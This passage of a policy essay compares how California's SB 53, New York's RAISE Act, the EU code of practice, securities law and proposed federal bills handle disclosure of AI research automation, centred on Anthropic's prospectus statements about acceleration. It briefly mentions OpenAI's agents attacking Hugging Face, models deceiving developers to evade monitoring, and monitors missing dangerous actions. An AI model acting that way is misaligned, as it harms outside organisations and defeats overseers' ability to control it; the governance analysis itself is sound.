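*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from California Senator Scott Wiener, presents his bill SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The strictest requirements in SB 53 apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. The public cannot read these summaries, which the law exempts from public records requests. The law does not require an outside audit of the framework or the summaries.

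SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe and that the company's progress had plausibly doubled. Only the judgement about risk clearly belongs in a summary to the state. Charnock and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify what companies should disclose about their internal models.

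The duty to report incidents is also narrow. IFP concludes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In California, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked for a broader rule. In September its chief global affairs officer wrote that developers should have to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into and materially affect (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

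Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. The law's whistleblower protections may matter more. IFP thinks they could cover an employee who reasonably believes that the company's automated research is creating a catastrophic danger.

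New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. OpenAI describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as sharing common requirements. It is unclear whether SB 315 goes further on internal use, or whether it requires an outside auditor to check what companies report about that use.

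### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering AI R&D automation. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on how they use each model that could pose the most serious risks, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock et al.).

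Under the code, a developer can describe AI's role without giving a number. It could write that a model helps produce and review training code, which would be true whether the model wrote 10% of that code or 90%. The duty to report begins only when the developer puts a model on the European market, so Anthropic's Model 2, which the company did not plan to release, could do months of research without prompting a report.

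| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report about internal use | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | A framework and private reports | A description of how they use each model |
| Who sees it | The public sees the framework, and the state the summaries | The public sees the framework, and the state the reports | The AI Office |
| How often | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Incidents within 72 hours | At release, then at least every six months for the most capable models |
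| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement of the AI Act's duties a year later |
| Measure of AI's share of research or of its pace | None | None | None |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

These rules could still become more useful without new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. California runs the channel companies use to submit their quarterly summaries, so it could invite them to include a figure for AI's share of their research. Companies could decline, since the law doesn't mention such a figure.

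### What Anthropic told investors

The most consequential statement about acceleration in late 2026 was made under securities law, in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. A prospectus describes a company and its risks to people who might buy its shares. Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June. The public version is 335 pages long, with 93 pages on risks, and Anthropic amended it twice before its shares began trading on 19 November.

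*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with an AI co-author, compares the three versions' statements about the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy and about the company's ability to notice a speed-up.

| Date of filing | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. |
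| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the past, it had failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. |
| 10 November | It had determined that it met the threshold. |

Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The determination and the system card are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. METR's review, published between the two amendments, had found that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

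Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public is supposed to learn from the Risk Reports whether the company has crossed this threshold, but anyone who relied on them would have missed the news. It is also unclear whether the policy's extra duties apply yet, because some of them concern Risk Reports that cover a model past the threshold, and Anthropic's determination was about future models.

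The determination is self-reported, and Anthropic provided little information for checking it. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

Anthropic also disclosed in the October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) says the delay was to better protect the model's weights from theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) calls the delay a pause in training. An outsider checking for a pause would look for a gap in the computing records, but the only trace of a late start would be the old schedule.

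Anthropic told investors about the delay five weeks before Amodei announced it in his essay, saying that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches complains that the company presented the same fact as a business risk before the listing and as safety leadership afterwards, though both descriptions can be accurate.

### Why a prospectus carries more liability than a blog post

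Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show they took reasonable care, so several sets of lawyers have reason to question a sentence before it goes in.

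A blog post carries some legal risk as well. Investors in a listed company can sue over a fraudulent post, but they generally have to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. They must also show that the post caused their loss. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith, and only California's attorney general can seek the fine for a violation.

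Liability may explain one of the changes in Anthropic's wording. In October, Anthropic wrote that it might notice an acceleration too late, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. US courts have found that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a mere possibility when it has already happened.

A stated expectation is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. Courts ask whether the company sincerely held the opinion, and whether it misled a reasonable investor by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had decided by 10 November that it met the threshold, but weaker evidence that this decision was right. Fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list more risks. Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock-market listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies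 commonly include a sprawling set of them.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Accountants audit the financial statements, but they don't test whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

### What matters to investors

Securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning roughly what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts judge whether a possible future event is material by weighing its probability against its likely effect on the company. Harm to people other than investors counts only as far as it would affect the value of the company's shares.

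Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $500 billion, of which its developer would have to pay $10 billion. The expected cost is $100 million to the developer and $4.9 billion to the rest of society. CBS News reported expectations that Anthropic would be worth more than $1 trillion, and $100 million is 0.01% of $1 trillion. An investor could reasonably ignore a cost that small, but a government could not reasonably ignore the $4.9 billion cost to everyone else.

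Anthropic's filing discusses the dangers of automated research at length but connects them to the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a warning that AI's contribution to research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which could harm the business. According to CBS News, Anthropic also told investors that recursive self-improvement could pass flaws on to later models, where they would be hard to detect.

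The same process is part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger. Investors want to know whether automated research will make money and whether rivals are ahead. They have less reason to ask what share of computing power goes to safety or how many dangerous actions the monitors miss.

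As a listed company, Anthropic must now file reports every quarter and update them when its main risks change materially. Outside researchers have asked for this kind of regular timetable, but it doesn't require Anthropic to calculate an acceleration factor or to define it the same way in each report. Developers that don't sell securities to the public don't have to file these reports.

### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

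In June 2026, before publishing its own first account of research automation, OpenAI proposed a national law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The law would have companies publish reports on how they "responsibly track progress towards RSI" (recursive self-improvement), with redactions for security and trade secrets. A company could arguably comply by describing its method without publishing any results. The measurements would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI models.

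Under the blueprint, an independent auditor would examine each year whether a large developer had followed the safety rules. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically review the RSI measurements and the most capable internal models. CAISI would also test the most capable models before they were released to the public, but it could not block their release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

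OpenAI concedes that policymakers "lack reliable ways to measure progress" towards RSI and asks CAISI to develop them urgently. This supports a criticism by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which argues that many of the blueprint's duties can't begin until after other steps that OpenAI doesn't spell out. Assessors can't check measurements against CAISI's methods until CAISI develops them, and it needs money and staff to do that. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place its staff inside frontier companies.

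IFP asks Congress for a narrower law than OpenAI does. It would leave the figures on automation voluntary and make companies disclose how they manage the risks, what incidents occur and how they want their models to behave. It also wants protection for whistleblowers, and it thinks existing federal bills would achieve much of this:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers explain publicly how they review risk assessments before deploying a model internally. They would also send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
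- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover an internal model that, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development.

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering what current laws leave out, but its wording has gaps. Anthropic's agents mostly work on goals that people set, so a company could argue that such agents had never sped up research "unprompted", however much of the research they did. Another gap is that reports under the bill would show that a model has an ability, but not how fast the company is progressing.

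In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) extended the idea to work inside the company. Under his plan, developers would assess the risks before training a frontier model or deploying it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

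OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether federal law should override state rules on the same frontier risks. OpenAI wants it to, though it supports state laws until Congress acts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. If Congress adopted OpenAI's version and then let its measures go out of date, California could not require better ones.

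### The case against rules now

The Trump administration prefers companies to regulate themselves, as they promised to do in the voluntary White House accord. InfoCom reports that Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk of China catching up, and has warned that strict rules could slow American progress. This is a stronger objection to a mandatory wait or a power to block training than to a duty to report, because compiling a few figures each quarter takes some staff time but doesn't stop any research.

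A more specific objection is that the measures are too new to write into law. Anthropic's index is a prototype, OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and METR's estimate changes greatly with its assumptions. A law that required today's version of any of these could have companies reporting a misleading number for years. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic similarly worried that AI laws written too early would impose pointless compliance work and miss the most important risks, so it favoured transparency first.

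He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. This is a reason to wait for better measures, but not for long, because if AI research is accelerating, people most need a metric during the years spent perfecting it.

Securities law contains no metric for AI progress, yet it gave Anthropic reason to state where it stood against a threshold in its own policy, and to correct that statement twice in 15 days. A reporting law could also work without a common metric, by requiring each developer to publish every quarter where it stands against its own thresholds, along with the method and data it used, with penalties for misleading the public. CAISI could add common measures as they matured. Results would not be comparable between companies at first, and a developer with vague thresholds could comply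 more easily, so the law would also have to require every developer to set a threshold for the pace of its research.

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
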